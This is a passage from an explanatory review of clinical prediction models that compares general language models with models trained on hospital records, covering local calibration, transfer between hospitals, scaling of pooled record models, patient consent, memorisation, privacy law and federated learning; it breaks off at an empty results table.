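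NYU also supplied the pretraining notes, the labels, the test and the people who ran it. Testing on notes from 2024 guards against a model repeating what it has memorised, but Lang1 had still learned how NYU's doctors write and how its wards work. That is a benefit for a hospital that only wants predictions about its own patients. Jiang and colleagues put the computing cost of Lang1-1B at about $180,000, for 30 days on 64 processors. Outsiders can't download the notes to check the results, though the team plans to let trusted researchers submit models for testing.

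Eric Oermann, who worked on Lang1, also led the 2026 comparison in which general chatbots beat two clinical products on doctors' queries. That result is compatible with Lang1's because the literature usually contains the answer to a doctor's query, but not whether an insurer will refuse a particular claim.

### Severity and local practice

Death was the exception. DeepSeek R1, with no training at NYU, predicted death with an AUROC of 0.942, only 0.017 below Lang1-1B, but never exceeded 0.711 on the other four tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that papers and case reports describe the signs of approaching death, so a model can learn them from public text. Readmission, length of stay and insurance denial depend more on how a particular hospital and its insurers behave, and the web has much less about that.

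*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, University of California, Los Angeles, October 2026) tests a model of the same name on different patients, from MIMIC-IV. The model reads a record and a question once and gives each possible answer a probability, without writing out any reasoning. The paper compares it with two simple methods trained on up to 1,000 labelled patients. One is boosted trees using codes and measurements, and the other is logistic regression on the words in the written-out record.

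| Outcome | MedJev, zero-shot | Qwen3.5-9B, zero-shot | Boosted trees | Word-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.926 | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Stay of more than 7 days | 0.688 | 0.664 | 0.719 | 0.734 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.671 | 0.650 | 0.684 | 0.654 |
| Admission, judged at emergency triage | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.809 | 0.742 |
| Admission, judged 2 hours after arrival | 0.742 | 0.769 | 0.824 | 0.784 |

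MedJev was "zero-shot" only in the sense that it had no labelled examples of these outcomes. Its developers had already trained it on patient records when they adapted it on MIMIC-IV notes. Qwen3.5-9B, the general model it was built on, is the better test of training on public text, and its score of 0.899 for predicting death is about the same as that of the boosted trees. The version with two billion parameters scored only 0.711, so tests of small general models, such as the one by Gupta and colleagues, may understate what general knowledge can contribute.

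The pattern mostly fits the proposed explanation. General knowledge was enough to predict death, but local training did better at predicting long stays and admission from the emergency department, where the number of free beds and the hospital's own rules affect the decision. Lee and colleagues interpret their results the same way. The Stanford record model's lead on operational questions is also consistent with this explanation.

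Death is also easier to predict. Nearly every method scores higher on it, including those with no general knowledge, so a high zero-shot score alone is weak evidence that a model can do without patient data. The size of the gap between zero-shot and locally trained models is better evidence, but only 2.6% of the test patients in MIMIC-IV died, and the difference between MedJev and the boosted trees in predicting death could be due to chance.

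Readmission fits less well. If it depended heavily on local practice, local training should have helped, but the boosted trees led MedJev by only 0.013, also within the range of chance, probably because of the 1,000-label limit. Gupta and colleagues' lighter model, trained on MIMIC-IV codes alone with more than 400,000 labelled stays, reached 0.765 for readmission. The two studies selected patients differently, but the gap in scores is large for the same hospital and nearly the same prediction task.

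Local habits are least able to explain the results for the burden of chronic illness. NYU measures this burden by the Charlson index, which adds up published weights for conditions such as heart failure and diabetes. Doctors usually list these conditions in the admission note, so a general model should be able to recognise them, but DeepSeek R1 scored no higher than 0.711. Local habits could explain part of this, because NYU calculates the index from diagnosis codes and leaves out any disease that is mentioned in the note but not coded. The models may also have been bad at the arithmetic, or at choosing among five ranges of the score. MedHELM found that models were weak at calculating medical scores from notes, a weakness unrelated to local practice.

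Where local practice matters, a simple model can sometimes learn enough about it from few patients. Boosted trees needed about 100 labelled visits to match MedJev when predicting admission two hours after arrival, and about 200 when predicting it at triage. The word-based model needed about 200 stays to match MedJev on length of stay. For death, neither method matched it with up to 1,000 labels. A hospital could collect 200 labelled visits in a few days, without pretraining a model or sharing records.

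### Results that disagree

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports much better zero-shot predictions from notes than the NYU team found. On MIMIC-IV notes, DeepSeek R1 predicted death with an AUROC of 0.976, and OpenAI's o3-mini predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.876. The best fine-tuned BERT-type model, GatorTron, reached 0.915 for death and 0.760 for readmission, even though its pretraining data included a very large collection of clinical notes. Taken at face value, these results would mean that general models no longer need training on records, even to predict readmission.

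The readmission score is suspiciously high. NYUTron reached 0.799 with hundreds of thousands of labelled notes, and no study of MIMIC-IV's coded records described above exceeds 0.775. Something about the notes, or about how the team chose its patients, probably made the task easier. MIMIC-IV's notes include discharge summaries, and one written after a patient's death would also reveal the outcome in the mortality task. The test was also small, which left considerable uncertainty, and GatorTron's readmission score had a standard deviation of about 0.04.

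GatorTron could process only 512 word pieces at a time, against about 160,000 for DeepSeek R1. This limit comes from the model's age, not its training text. Clinical-Longformer, another BERT-type model, can process 4,096 word pieces and did no better at predicting readmission (0.756), so the limit is probably not the whole explanation.

Zhu and colleagues' findings on coded records were closer to those of the other studies. Models trained on many labelled patients still did best, and general models beat most conventional models only when the conventional models had just ten patients to learn from. An earlier study by Brown, Yan and colleagues, *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, was less favourable to general models. It found that boosted trees trained on records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those language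 models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### Turning a ranking into a risk

MedJev ranked patients well by their risk of death but overestimated that risk, predicting 31% on average when 2.6% of the patients died. This is the same problem as with local disease rates, since the model had no information on how rarely patients on those wards die.

A small amount of local data fixes most of this. Lee and colleagues used Platt scaling, which adjusts the log-odds of every prediction p with the same two numbers, a and c:

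new log-odds = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + c

If a is 1, the adjustment divides everyone's odds by the same number. Dividing by 17 turns a risk of 31% (odds of about 0.45) into a risk of 2.6% (odds of about 0.027). A patient the model had put at 80% (odds of 4) would drop to about 19%. As long as a is positive, the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change.

Platt scaling with 50 labelled patients reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk of death from 0.286 to about 0.03, and the largest set of labels reduced it to 0.007. Platt scaling can't fix a poor ranking of patients by risk, so a hospital would still do better to train its own model to predict emergency admissions. To predict death, it could use a general model's ranking and use local records only to set the level of risk.

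Fine-tuning a model on local labels can also calibrate its predicted risks as a by-product. After fine-tuning, Lang1's predicted risks were close to the actual rates on all five of its tasks.

### Forecasts from simulated futures

Some models trained on patient records simulate a patient's future, which seems to avoid the need for labels. Developers call these forecasts zero-shot because no one fits a predictor, although the model has usually learned from the histories of many thousands of patients. Bedi, Fries and Shah warned in a Stanford HAI article that the share of simulated futures in which an outcome occurs may not match the patient's real risk. Developers' methods give several reasons to take this warning seriously.

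The number of simulated futures limits how finely a model can estimate a patient's risk. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a test with 20 futures per patient, so if all 20 finish, the estimate can only be a multiple of 5%. If a patient's true risk of dying is 2% and the model simulates it perfectly, there is still a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that none of the 20 futures includes a death, which would make the estimated risk zero. With 100 futures, that chance is 13%. An outcome that affects one patient in 1,000 would be absent from all 100 futures nine times in ten.

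Running more simulations takes more computing. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) tested a record model with 50 simulated futures per patient and limited each task to 5,000 test patients because of the computing required. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) proposes two alternative estimators, SCOPE and REACH, to make such forecasts more efficient.

Some simulated futures reach the maximum length without a valid ending. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* excluded these and calculated the risk from the rest. If 16 of 20 futures finish and four of those end in death, the reported risk is 25%. It should have been 40% if all four unfinished futures would also have ended in death, and 20% if none would have. Very ill patients have more tests and treatments, so their simulated stays may be the most likely to reach the maximum length. The developers of CEHR-XGPT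 discarded futures that stopped too early and generated new ones, which keeps the number of futures constant but could introduce the same kind of error.

Simulations also become less realistic as they get longer. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) measures this for 670 patients, with 16 simulated futures of up to 14 days each. It compares how often each kind of event occurred in the simulations and in reality, using a distance from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no overlap). Even after recalibration, the distance grew by about 0.038 each time the number of simulated events doubled, or about 0.3 over the eight doublings from one event to 256. This drift would affect a forecast for the next few hours much less than one for the next month, the period that matters for readmission.

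## Whether models carry over from one hospital to another

Lang1 and NYUTron made their best predictions about patients of the health system that trained them. Most hospitals will never train such a model and would have to use one trained elsewhere, which may do worse on their own patients. Wornow and colleagues wrote that models trained on large record collections perform better on unfamiliar data. Supporters of public text can answer that a model trained on one hospital's records mostly learns that hospital's peculiarities.

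A model may perform poorly at a new hospital because it was trained on public text, or because its training data was too narrow, whatever the source. If narrow data is the cause, a model trained on one hospital's records should also do poorly elsewhere. The tests so far fit this second explanation better, although several models trained on records did transfer well.

### Codes a model cannot read

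Developers of a record model fix its vocabulary before pretraining. The vocabulary of CLMBR-T-Base, the Stanford record model, contains 26,249 codes. If another hospital's record contains a code outside that vocabulary, the software drops the event. For example, if the hospital's code for furosemide isn't in the vocabulary, the model's input won't show that a patient has taken the drug for years. Writing out codes as descriptions, as tEHR does, avoids this problem.

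Before a hospital can use the record model itself, it has to translate its codes. The team looks for an exact match, then an official equivalent, then a broader code. The code for acute on chronic systolic heart failure might become plain "heart failure", which omits that the patient has recently got worse.

Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, measured the effect of a fixed vocabulary using data from the UK Biobank, a research cohort of about half a million British volunteers. They used the general-practice and hospital records of 387,464 participants to predict 25 outcomes over the following year: hospital admission, death and the onset of 23 diseases. The records contained 50,702 different codes. In about two weeks of work, the team translated 7,969 of them (16%) into CLMBR-T-Base's vocabulary. The translated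 codes accounted for only a quarter of the recorded events.

Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the general model that had tied with CLMBR-T-Base on Stanford's EHRSHOT benchmark, received the description of every code. The team then repeated the test after removing from Qwen's input all the codes that CLMBR-T-Base could not process. They fitted both models' predictors on data from British patients, so both approaches still used local labels. The table shows the results with all the labels.

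| Method | Codes available | Average AUROC | Tasks won, tied and lost against CLMBR-T-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | All | 0.751 | 6, 19, 0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Only those CLMBR-T-Base can read | 0.743 | 2, 23, 0 |
| CLMBR-T-Base | Only those it can read | 0.736 | – |
| Counts of codes, boosted trees | All | 0.708 | – |

Hiding the codes turned four of Qwen's six wins into ties and cut its AUROC lead by about half. Both runs used the same patients, labels and general model, so the lost part of the lead must have come from codes that only Qwen could use.

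That probably doesn't explain all of Qwen's lead over CLMBR-T-Base. With only eight positive and eight negative examples per task, the restricted version of Qwen still did better on five tasks and worse on two. Hegselmann and colleagues attribute the remaining lead to slightly better generalisation. Qwen's size may also contribute, since it has more than 50 times as many parameters.

CLMBR-T-Base did surprisingly well given that it had lost three-quarters of the events. Medical records are repetitive, and a diabetic patient's drugs, blood tests and diagnoses all point to the same disease. In the Stanford data, removing any one category of code made little difference to Qwen's predictions, except that removing laboratory results made it worse at predicting them. The British test also left out the values of laboratory tests because the team could not harmonise them, so it is weak evidence of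 how well either model handles measurements from another country.

### Differences that remain when the codes match

Two hospitals can use the same code for a blood test but record the result in different units. For the same normal glucose level, an American laboratory might report 90 mg/dL and a Canadian one 5 mmol/L. Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *FoMoH*, could not run MOTOR, Stanford's patient-record model, on Columbia University's patients because the two institutions represented units differently. Results for the same blood may also shift slightly when a laboratory replaces an analyser, and no code records the change.

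The patients may also differ between hospitals. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, pretrained models on patient records from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and tested them both there and on adults in MIMIC-IV, a Boston dataset. Some versions recorded the time of each event as the patient's age in days. These beat the alternative on 71 of 74 tasks in Toronto but lost their advantage in Boston, where the patients' ages were very different. Storing a test and its result as one unit instead of two helped in both places. This design relies on the link between a test and its result, which is the same everywhere.

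Differences in hospitals' habits of care are harder to detect. Suppose doctors at one hospital measure lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, only in patients who look very ill. A model trained there can learn to treat the test order itself as a warning sign. At a hospital that measures lactate in every emergency patient, the same model would raise far too many alarms. Note templates can mislead a language model in a similar way. If only one ward uses a certain heading and its patients are sicker, the model can learn to treat the heading as a sign of severe illness.

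A model's performance can also vary within a single health system. NYUTron's AUROC for readmission was 0.90 in neurology and 0.68 in general internal medicine. Its AUROC was 0.841 on notes from the same years as its training notes, but 0.802 on notes from the next seven months. Jiang and colleagues found its performance also varied from month to month. July, when new doctors start work, was the second-worst month on average, though they say they need more years of data to know whether the new doctors' writing is the reason.

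### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known failure of this kind involved a model developed on patient data rather than public text. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, used about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems to build a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*, tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all hospital stays.

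Epic disputed the findings. It overhauled the model in 2022, according to the health news site STAT. It changed the definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and began advising hospitals to train the model on their own records before using it. Antibiotic orders are a poor basis for an early warning because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

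The model was trained on real records from three health systems but was still unreliable at another. The changes Epic made suggest that differences between hospitals were only part of the problem, since a badly chosen definition of sepsis would have made the model less reliable at any hospital.

### A shared record model in Toronto, Boston and Pavia

In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) cite the Epic validation as evidence that single-purpose models often adapt poorly to new sites. They tested whether CLMBR-T-Base adapts better, using records from SickKids (median patient age 7) and MIMIC-IV (median age 56). The eight predicted outcomes were death, a long stay, readmission and five abnormal laboratory results.

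The team again fitted local predictors to each record model's embeddings. The table gives the simple average of the eight AUROCs. (The paper's own averages, which come from resampling, differ by at most 0.004.)

| Model | SickKids | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, trained locally on counts | 0.853 | 0.805 |
| Record model pretrained at the other of these two hospitals | 0.851 | 0.782 |
| Stanford record model, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.826 |
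| Stanford record model, continued pretraining on local records | 0.901 | 0.844 |
| Record model pretrained locally from scratch | 0.899 | 0.848 |

The unchanged Stanford model did at least as well as locally trained tree-based models, although its lead could be due to chance. It did so even though unreadable codes left it with 51% fewer events than the local record model processed at SickKids and 31% fewer in MIMIC-IV. After continued pretraining on local records, its lead over the tree-based models was statistically significant at both hospitals.

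Locally trained boosted trees still predicted long stays better than the Stanford model at both hospitals, even after the Stanford model had undergone continued pretraining (0.866 against 0.839 at SickKids). This fits the pattern seen at NYU and in MIMIC-IV.

The study supports the middle view, though the amount of local data needed may not be "modest". After continued pretraining, 128 labelled examples were enough to match tree-based models trained on every label, but the continued pretraining itself took far more data. To match a record model pretrained locally from scratch, the Stanford model needed 10% of the SickKids records or 40% of those in MIMIC-IV, which is more than 100,000 patients in each case. These records don't need labels, but a small hospital may not have that many. Several of the model's developers also took part in the study.

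Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), an Italian team, later tested the same model independently in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, using it to predict length of stay for 81,371 admissions to a hospital in Pavia. Their translation covered 98% of diagnosis codes, 75% of procedures and 69% of laboratory tests, but only 36% of drugs. The best predictor using the Stanford embeddings explained 70.5% of the variation in log-transformed length of stay (an R² of 0.705), and the best using counts of codes explained 68.5%.

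The model transferred successfully, but using embeddings instead of counts reduced the typical error only slightly, from 3.1 or 3.2 days to 3.0. Much of the R² came from distinguishing types of ward, since a simple model with only age, sex, department and recent admissions reached 0.5. Within rehabilitation and cancer wards, counts did slightly better than the embeddings.

The results also depended on how many admissions a patient had. The embeddings outperformed counts for patients with a single admission (0.797 to 0.726), but counts did better for those with several (0.679 to 0.618). One would expect the reverse, because developers build record models to make use of long histories. Nicora and colleagues conclude that the errors are still too large for clinical use.

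### From New York to Boston

The NYU language models avoid the problem of codes because they take notes as input. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned NYUTron on 42,180 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a Boston dataset, and compared it with BioClinicalBERT, the version of ClinicalBERT that started from BioBERT and has the same design and size as NYUTron. BioClinicalBERT should have had the advantage because it had been pretrained on MIMIC notes, but NYUTron predicted readmission better, with an AUROC of 0.670 against 0.632. Pretraining on a large collection of notes from New York therefore helped more in Boston than pretraining on a small collection from Boston.

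Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a fine-tuned model carries over to another hospital. They fine-tuned Lang1-1B on labelled NYU notes and tested it on MIMIC-III patients in Boston, without training it on any data from that hospital. They did the same with Llama 3.2 1B, a general model of the same size, and compared both with versions fine-tuned on MIMIC-III. The table shows the AUROC on the Boston patients.

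| Outcome | Lang1, tuned at NYU | Lang1, tuned in Boston | Llama, tuned at NYU | Llama, tuned in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.664 | 0.677 | 0.608 | 0.583 |
| Death in hospital | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.831 | 0.773 |
| Length of stay | 0.652 | 0.648 | 0.616 | 0.552 |

Lang1 scored at most 0.018 lower when tuned on New York's labels instead of Boston's, which is roughly within the margin of error. Its readmission score was about 0.10 lower in Boston than at NYU because the Boston patients, who had all been in intensive care, were harder to predict. A version tuned in Boston scored almost as low, so the gap is not a failure of transfer. An external score is hard to interpret without a locally trained model to compare it with.

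Llama, the general model, also transferred. It did better in Boston after training on NYU's labels than after training on Boston's own, probably because NYU had far more of them (8.6 times as many for readmission). The advantage disappeared when the team cut the NYU set to the size of Boston's. Pretraining on clinical notes added 0.056 for predicting readmission but almost nothing for predicting death, where Llama tuned at NYU came within 0.006 of Lang1.

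These results favor training on records, but they cover transfer to only one other hospital. MIMIC-III comes from a large American teaching hospital about 200 miles from NYU. Its doctors write in English and have much the same training as NYU's. The results don't show how Lang1 would do in a rural clinic or in Pavia.

### Breadth of data and kind of data

Comparisons between public text and patient records usually change both the kind of data, such as articles, notes or codes, and its breadth, meaning how many hospitals, countries, years and types of patient it covers. Public text is broader than MIMIC, so when a general model beats a MIMIC-trained one at another hospital, either difference could be the reason. Li and colleagues found such a result when clinical T5 models did worse than general ones on another hospital's notes. The kind of data can't explain why NYUTron did better in Boston,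 because both models in that comparison had trained on clinical notes.

Models trained on notes from more hospitals have usually learned from more text too, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helped. NYU pretrained separate models on notes from its Manhattan hospital, its Brooklyn hospital and all four of its hospitals. The model trained on all four predicted readmission best in both Manhattan and Brooklyn, but it had also learned from the most text, with 4.1 billion words compared with 2.4 billion for Manhattan and 1.1 billion for Brooklyn. Fine-tuning on local labels always beat fine-tuning on the other hospital's labels.

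The multi-centre study by Guo and colleagues has the same limitation. The Stanford model transferred better than the models from SickKids or MIMIC-IV, and they conclude that pretraining on a larger and more diverse population makes a model trained on patient records more adaptable. Stanford's data covered more patients than either of the others and included both adults and children, so either difference could explain the result.

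To separate the effect of more data from the effect of more hospitals, a developer would hold the amount of data fixed and vary the number of hospitals. One model might train on a million patients from a single health system, another on 200,000 from each of five, and a third on 20,000 from each of fifty. The models would share a design and a vocabulary, and the patient histories would cover the same years and be similar in length. The developer would then test all three models at hospitals that had supplied no data, and repeat the experiment with different hospitals so that one unusual site could not skew the results. If performance rose with the number of hospitals, variety would be valuable in itself. If it stayed flat, a single large health system could train a model for everyone else.

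None of the studies described here ran this experiment, and it is unclear whether anyone has run it for a medical foundation model. Guo and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the hospital fixed and cutting its pretraining records to between 0.1% and 80%. NYU's team could have run a small version by training a model on 1.1 billion words from all four hospitals and comparing it with the one trained on Brooklyn's notes alone, although four hospitals under one management would only weakly test the effect of variety.

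## What pooling patient records would add and what it would cost

Pooling can add hospitals, patients or both, and the largest published training collections add both. As of August 2025, the patient-record model trained on the most events came from Epic, the record-software company whose sepsis model did badly in Michigan. Epic's Cosmos database combines de-identified records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems and links each patient's records across those systems. A man treated for heart failure in two cities should appear in it once, with his full history.

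### Comet and the scaling curves

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of three models of patient records pretrained on part of Cosmos. The training and test data cover 118 million patients and 115 billion coded events between January 2012 and April 2025, but include no doctors' notes. The models learn to predict the next event in a patient's record and make forecasts by simulating how the record might continue.

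Before training the final models, the team had to decide how to split a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. They fixed four budgets, trained models of different sizes on each, and noted which size had the lowest prediction error. The best number of parameters, N, and the best number of training tokens, D (a token is a code or part of one), both grew as a power of the computing budget, C:

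N = A × C^0.520

D = B × C^0.512

A and B are constants fitted to the results. With 100 times as much computing, the best model would have about 11 times as many parameters and train on about 11 times as many tokens. Language models follow nearly the same rule, but Comet did best with about 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual figure of around 20 for text.

Models that were better at predicting the next event were also better at nearly every medical forecast. The improvement followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Most tasks had not reached the plateau at one billion parameters, but each further step would need a much larger budget than the last.

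These curves do not show whether collecting more patients would help, because the final models all had the same patients available to them. The training set held about 136 billion tokens. The middle model, with 119 million parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, or about one pass through the set. The largest model trained on 1.7 trillion, or roughly 12 passes. Its lead over the middle model came from its size and the repetition, with no new patients. More patients might still have helped, since a model of that size could apparently have used far more records than even Epic had to offer, and fresh records usually improve a model more than repeated ones. Settling the question would require training the same model on a tenth of the patients.

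### Comet against task-specific models

The team tested Comet on 78 tasks. For comparison, they trained regressions, boosted trees and small transformers (the type of network behind language models) separately for each task and reported the best of them. Some of the results for the largest Comet model:

| Prediction | Comet compared with the best task-specific model |
|---|---|
| Complications after starting a new diabetes drug | Better on most tasks |
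| Heart disease and stroke in patients treated for high cholesterol | Worse on every diagnosis |
| Complications of high blood pressure | Better on about half of 10 tasks |
| Flare-ups of chronic disease, such as asthma attacks | Better on 4 of 5 |
| First diagnosis of six diseases in the general population | Better on 1 of 6 by AUROC |
| Number of hospital, emergency and outpatient visits in a year | Smaller error on all three |
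| Readmission within 30 days | AUROC of 0.770 against 0.717 |

Waxler and colleagues could not explain the failure on high cholesterol. On first diagnoses, Comet did better on all six diseases by a second measure, which gives a higher score when fewer of a model's alarms are false and suits rare outcomes better than AUROC does. Each of these diseases developed in fewer than 1.5% of patients, and the team ran only 60 simulations per patient. Scores rose with more simulations, so the counting method probably explains part of the shortfall.

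Bedi, Fries and Shah worry that simulated risks may not match real ones. Comet's results partly address this, because its predicted chances of a given number of visits within a year were close to the actual rates. But visits are fairly common, so this is little evidence about rare outcomes.

For a hospital deciding whether to contribute its records, the larger problem is that the task-specific models compared with Comet had also learned from Cosmos. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using pooled records, and it includes no model trained at a single hospital and no general language model adapted to local records. The nearest figure is from tEHR, the adapted general model, which reached 0.775 for 30-day readmission using one Boston hospital's records. The patients and definitions differ (Comet's test left out anyone readmitted within a day), so the scores shouldn't be used to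 rank the two models, but they don't suggest that training on 118 million patients made readmission much easier to predict.

### More patients or fuller records

A hospital system can also add more information about each patient. *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes Apollo, a model trained on 25 billion records of 7.2 million patients from one large US hospital system. The records span more than three decades and include images and clinical text as well as codes. Apollo has about 3,500 records per patient, compared with fewer than 1,000 for Comet, although the two teams may count records differently.

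Zhang and colleagues tested Apollo on 322 tasks, using records from 1.4 million patients they had kept out of training. Of these tasks, 261 were forecasts, including the onset of new diseases up to five years ahead, response to treatment and side effects. The other 61 tested whether the model could find similar patients or records. This is an impressive range for a single institution that didn't pool its records with others. But all the test patients came from the same hospital system as the training data, so the results don't show how well Apollo would work at hospitals outside it.

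### Rare diseases and small groups

The best argument for pooling patient records is that some kinds of patients are too rare to study otherwise. A single hospital can't use a better method or a larger budget to obtain cases it has never seen. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, about 26 of the 2.57 million patients in the Stanford record model's training data would have it, compared with about 1,180 of the 118 million in Comet's. There would be about one case in the Stanford data and 59 in Comet's for a developer studying how the disease progresses in a minority that makes up 5% of patients.

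A general model may already have learned the features of a disease from published case reports. Those reports are likely to leave out how the disease usually progresses, which pooled patient records could show.

The arithmetic alone does not establish that large pools help small groups. Waxler and colleagues did not test Comet's accuracy or the risks it predicted within particular groups of patients. They also kept only patients whose records showed enough regular contact with the health system, because a gap in the record could otherwise mean either good health or care at another hospital. People who seldom see a doctor, perhaps because they can't afford to, are the most likely to be excluded by this rule, and including more hospitals would not add them to the data.

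### Foresight and the purpose of the data

England can avoid this problem because nearly everyone is registered with the National Health Service (NHS), whether or not they have been ill lately. In May 2025, researchers at University College London and King's College London announced that they were training a national version of Foresight, a record model, on the de-identified records of 57 million people, covering about 10 billion events from late 2018 to 2023. An earlier version had used records from a few hospitals. The researchers hoped the national version would eventually predict complications early enough to prevent them, and would work for rare conditions and minorities that smaller datasets miss. They were still testing it and published no accuracy scores with the announcement, so for now Foresight is better evidence about consent than about accuracy.

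Some of the data came from family doctors, who had agreed during the pandemic to share their patients' records for research on COVID-19. The Foresight team had approval for a COVID-19 research project, and the model never left the NHS's secure computing environment. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners still objected that nobody had told them the records would be used to train a generative AI model, and questioned whether doctors had agreed to this. NHS England paused the project in June 2025 while it reviewed the complaint.

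The dispute was about how the records were used, not about a leak. Doctors and patients had accepted one use, and a model that can predict almost any disease has many others, even if its first project concerns COVID-19. The researchers fairly replied that a model of the pandemic's effects also needs to represent the rest of people's health. But permission for a specific study is a poor basis for training a general-purpose model, and the same problem will arise wherever a developer wants to reuse records collected for a narrower purpose. Withdrawal is also harder. Although a hospital can delete a person's record from a database, removing its influence from a trained model usually means retraining the model.

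### Whether a model can reveal its patients

De-identification removes names and addresses from the training data, but a model can still memorise what remains. An unusual sequence of diagnoses can be enough to identify someone.

Researchers use two main tests to check whether a model reveals information about patients in its training data. In an extraction test, they give the model the beginning of a real patient's record and check whether it completes the rest correctly. In a membership test, they check only whether the model predicts a record unusually well, which would suggest that the patient was in the training data. Revealing even that could be harmful, for example if all the training data came from an HIV clinic. Both tests need a comparison with patients who were not in the training data, because a model can predict some details from general medical knowledge. For example, it could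 correctly predict that a man with diabetes takes metformin because that is the most common drug for the disease, without revealing anything specific to him.

Tests of whether small models leak patient information have been moderately reassuring so far. Lehman and colleagues (2021) put invented names into MIMIC notes, trained BERT on them, then tried to recover which name went with which illness. Simple methods mostly failed, but the team warned that stronger attacks might succeed and that models that generate text could be more vulnerable. Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested a publicly available model trained on patient records and found that it revealed more when the attacker already knew more about the patient. An attacker who needs a dozen dated laboratory results to learn anything new probably already has the patient's record.

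Researchers have extracted names, telephone numbers and whole passages of training text from general language models. They have also found that memorisation increases with the size of the model and the number of times a passage occurs in training. Comet's largest model went through its records about 12 times. It may not have memorised any patients, since training on a record of common codes is unlikely to make a model store that patient separately, but a developer would want to test for memorisation before letting outsiders use the model.

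The patients who would gain most from pooled records are also the easiest to identify in them. Even among 118 million people, only one may have a particular rare disease, be a certain age and have had a transplant in a certain year. Developers can limit what a model learns from any one patient by adding random noise during training, a method called differential privacy. The noise tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups, which removes part of the reason for pooling.

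### What privacy law allows

US legal protection for patient records depends mainly on whether they still count as identifiable. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) stops applying to records once a hospital has de-identified them. To do that, the hospital must either remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most of the address and all parts of a date except the year, or have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. It may then share or sell the records for training without asking the patients.

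The date rule is less of an obstacle for a model trained on patient records than it sounds, because shifting the dates, as in MIMIC, preserves the intervals the model needs.

Records that still identify people are harder to use. A hospital may generally analyse its own records to run and improve its services, but for research it needs either the patients' authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. A middle category, the limited data set, may keep dates and some geography if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify anyone. An outside company can process identifiable records on the hospital's behalf, but it may use them for its own purposes only if its contract permits it.

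Patients can do little about the sharing of de-identified records, as a lawsuit in Chicago showed. The University of Chicago's medical centre had given Google several years of records for research on prediction, with dates and free-text notes still included. A former patient sued in 2019, arguing that Google could identify people by combining the records with its data on their movements. A court dismissed the case, and in 2023 an appeal court upheld the dismissal because the patient had not shown any harm that would entitle him to sue.

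The European Union's Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force in March 2025, requires hospitals and other holders of health data to make the data available for certain purposes, explicitly including training and testing AI systems. A developer applies to a national body for a permit, then works on the data in a secure environment and may take out only results that identify nobody. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising or for decisions that harm people, such as raising their insurance premiums. Most of these rules apply from March 2029.

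Patients will have a right to opt out, though each country may make exceptions for important public purposes. This gives Europeans more say than Americans have over de-identified records. The regulation also opens the records of hospitals that might never have volunteered them, so it could in time produce larger pools than US law has. However, developers will want to take their trained models out of the secure environment, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The developer has to show that the chance of extracting anyone's data is insignificant, which again calls for memorisation tests.

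### Federated learning, step by step

Hospitals can also train a shared model without moving any records, an approach called federated learning. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, tested this on 122,251 intensive-care stays from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine (also in Chicago) and the Boston hospital whose records make up the MIMIC dataset. Unusually, they could also pool all the data, which let them measure what federated learning loses compared with pooling.

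The hospitals first need the same vocabulary. Experts at each one had already translated its records into a common intensive-care format, and the team then turned every event into one of 1,344 tokens. Training goes as follows:

1. A central server sends every hospital the same untrained model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on part of its own records.
3. Each hospital sends back the model's parameters, without any records.
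4. The server averages the parameters and sends out the result, and the next round begins.

The standard method, FedAvg, gives more weight to hospitals with more data. If hospital k has n_k training stays out of a total of n, and its copy has parameters w_k, then the new shared model is

w = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here Northwestern would count for 54%, Boston for 28% and the University of Chicago for 18%. Five to ten rounds were enough, and continuing to 50 added almost nothing.

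The team cut off each patient's record 24 hours after admission and used the model's embedding to predict 12 later events, such as death, mechanical ventilation or dangerously low potassium. The table gives the average AUROC across the three hospitals.

| Model | Trained at the same hospital | Trained at one other hospital | Trained on all three, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
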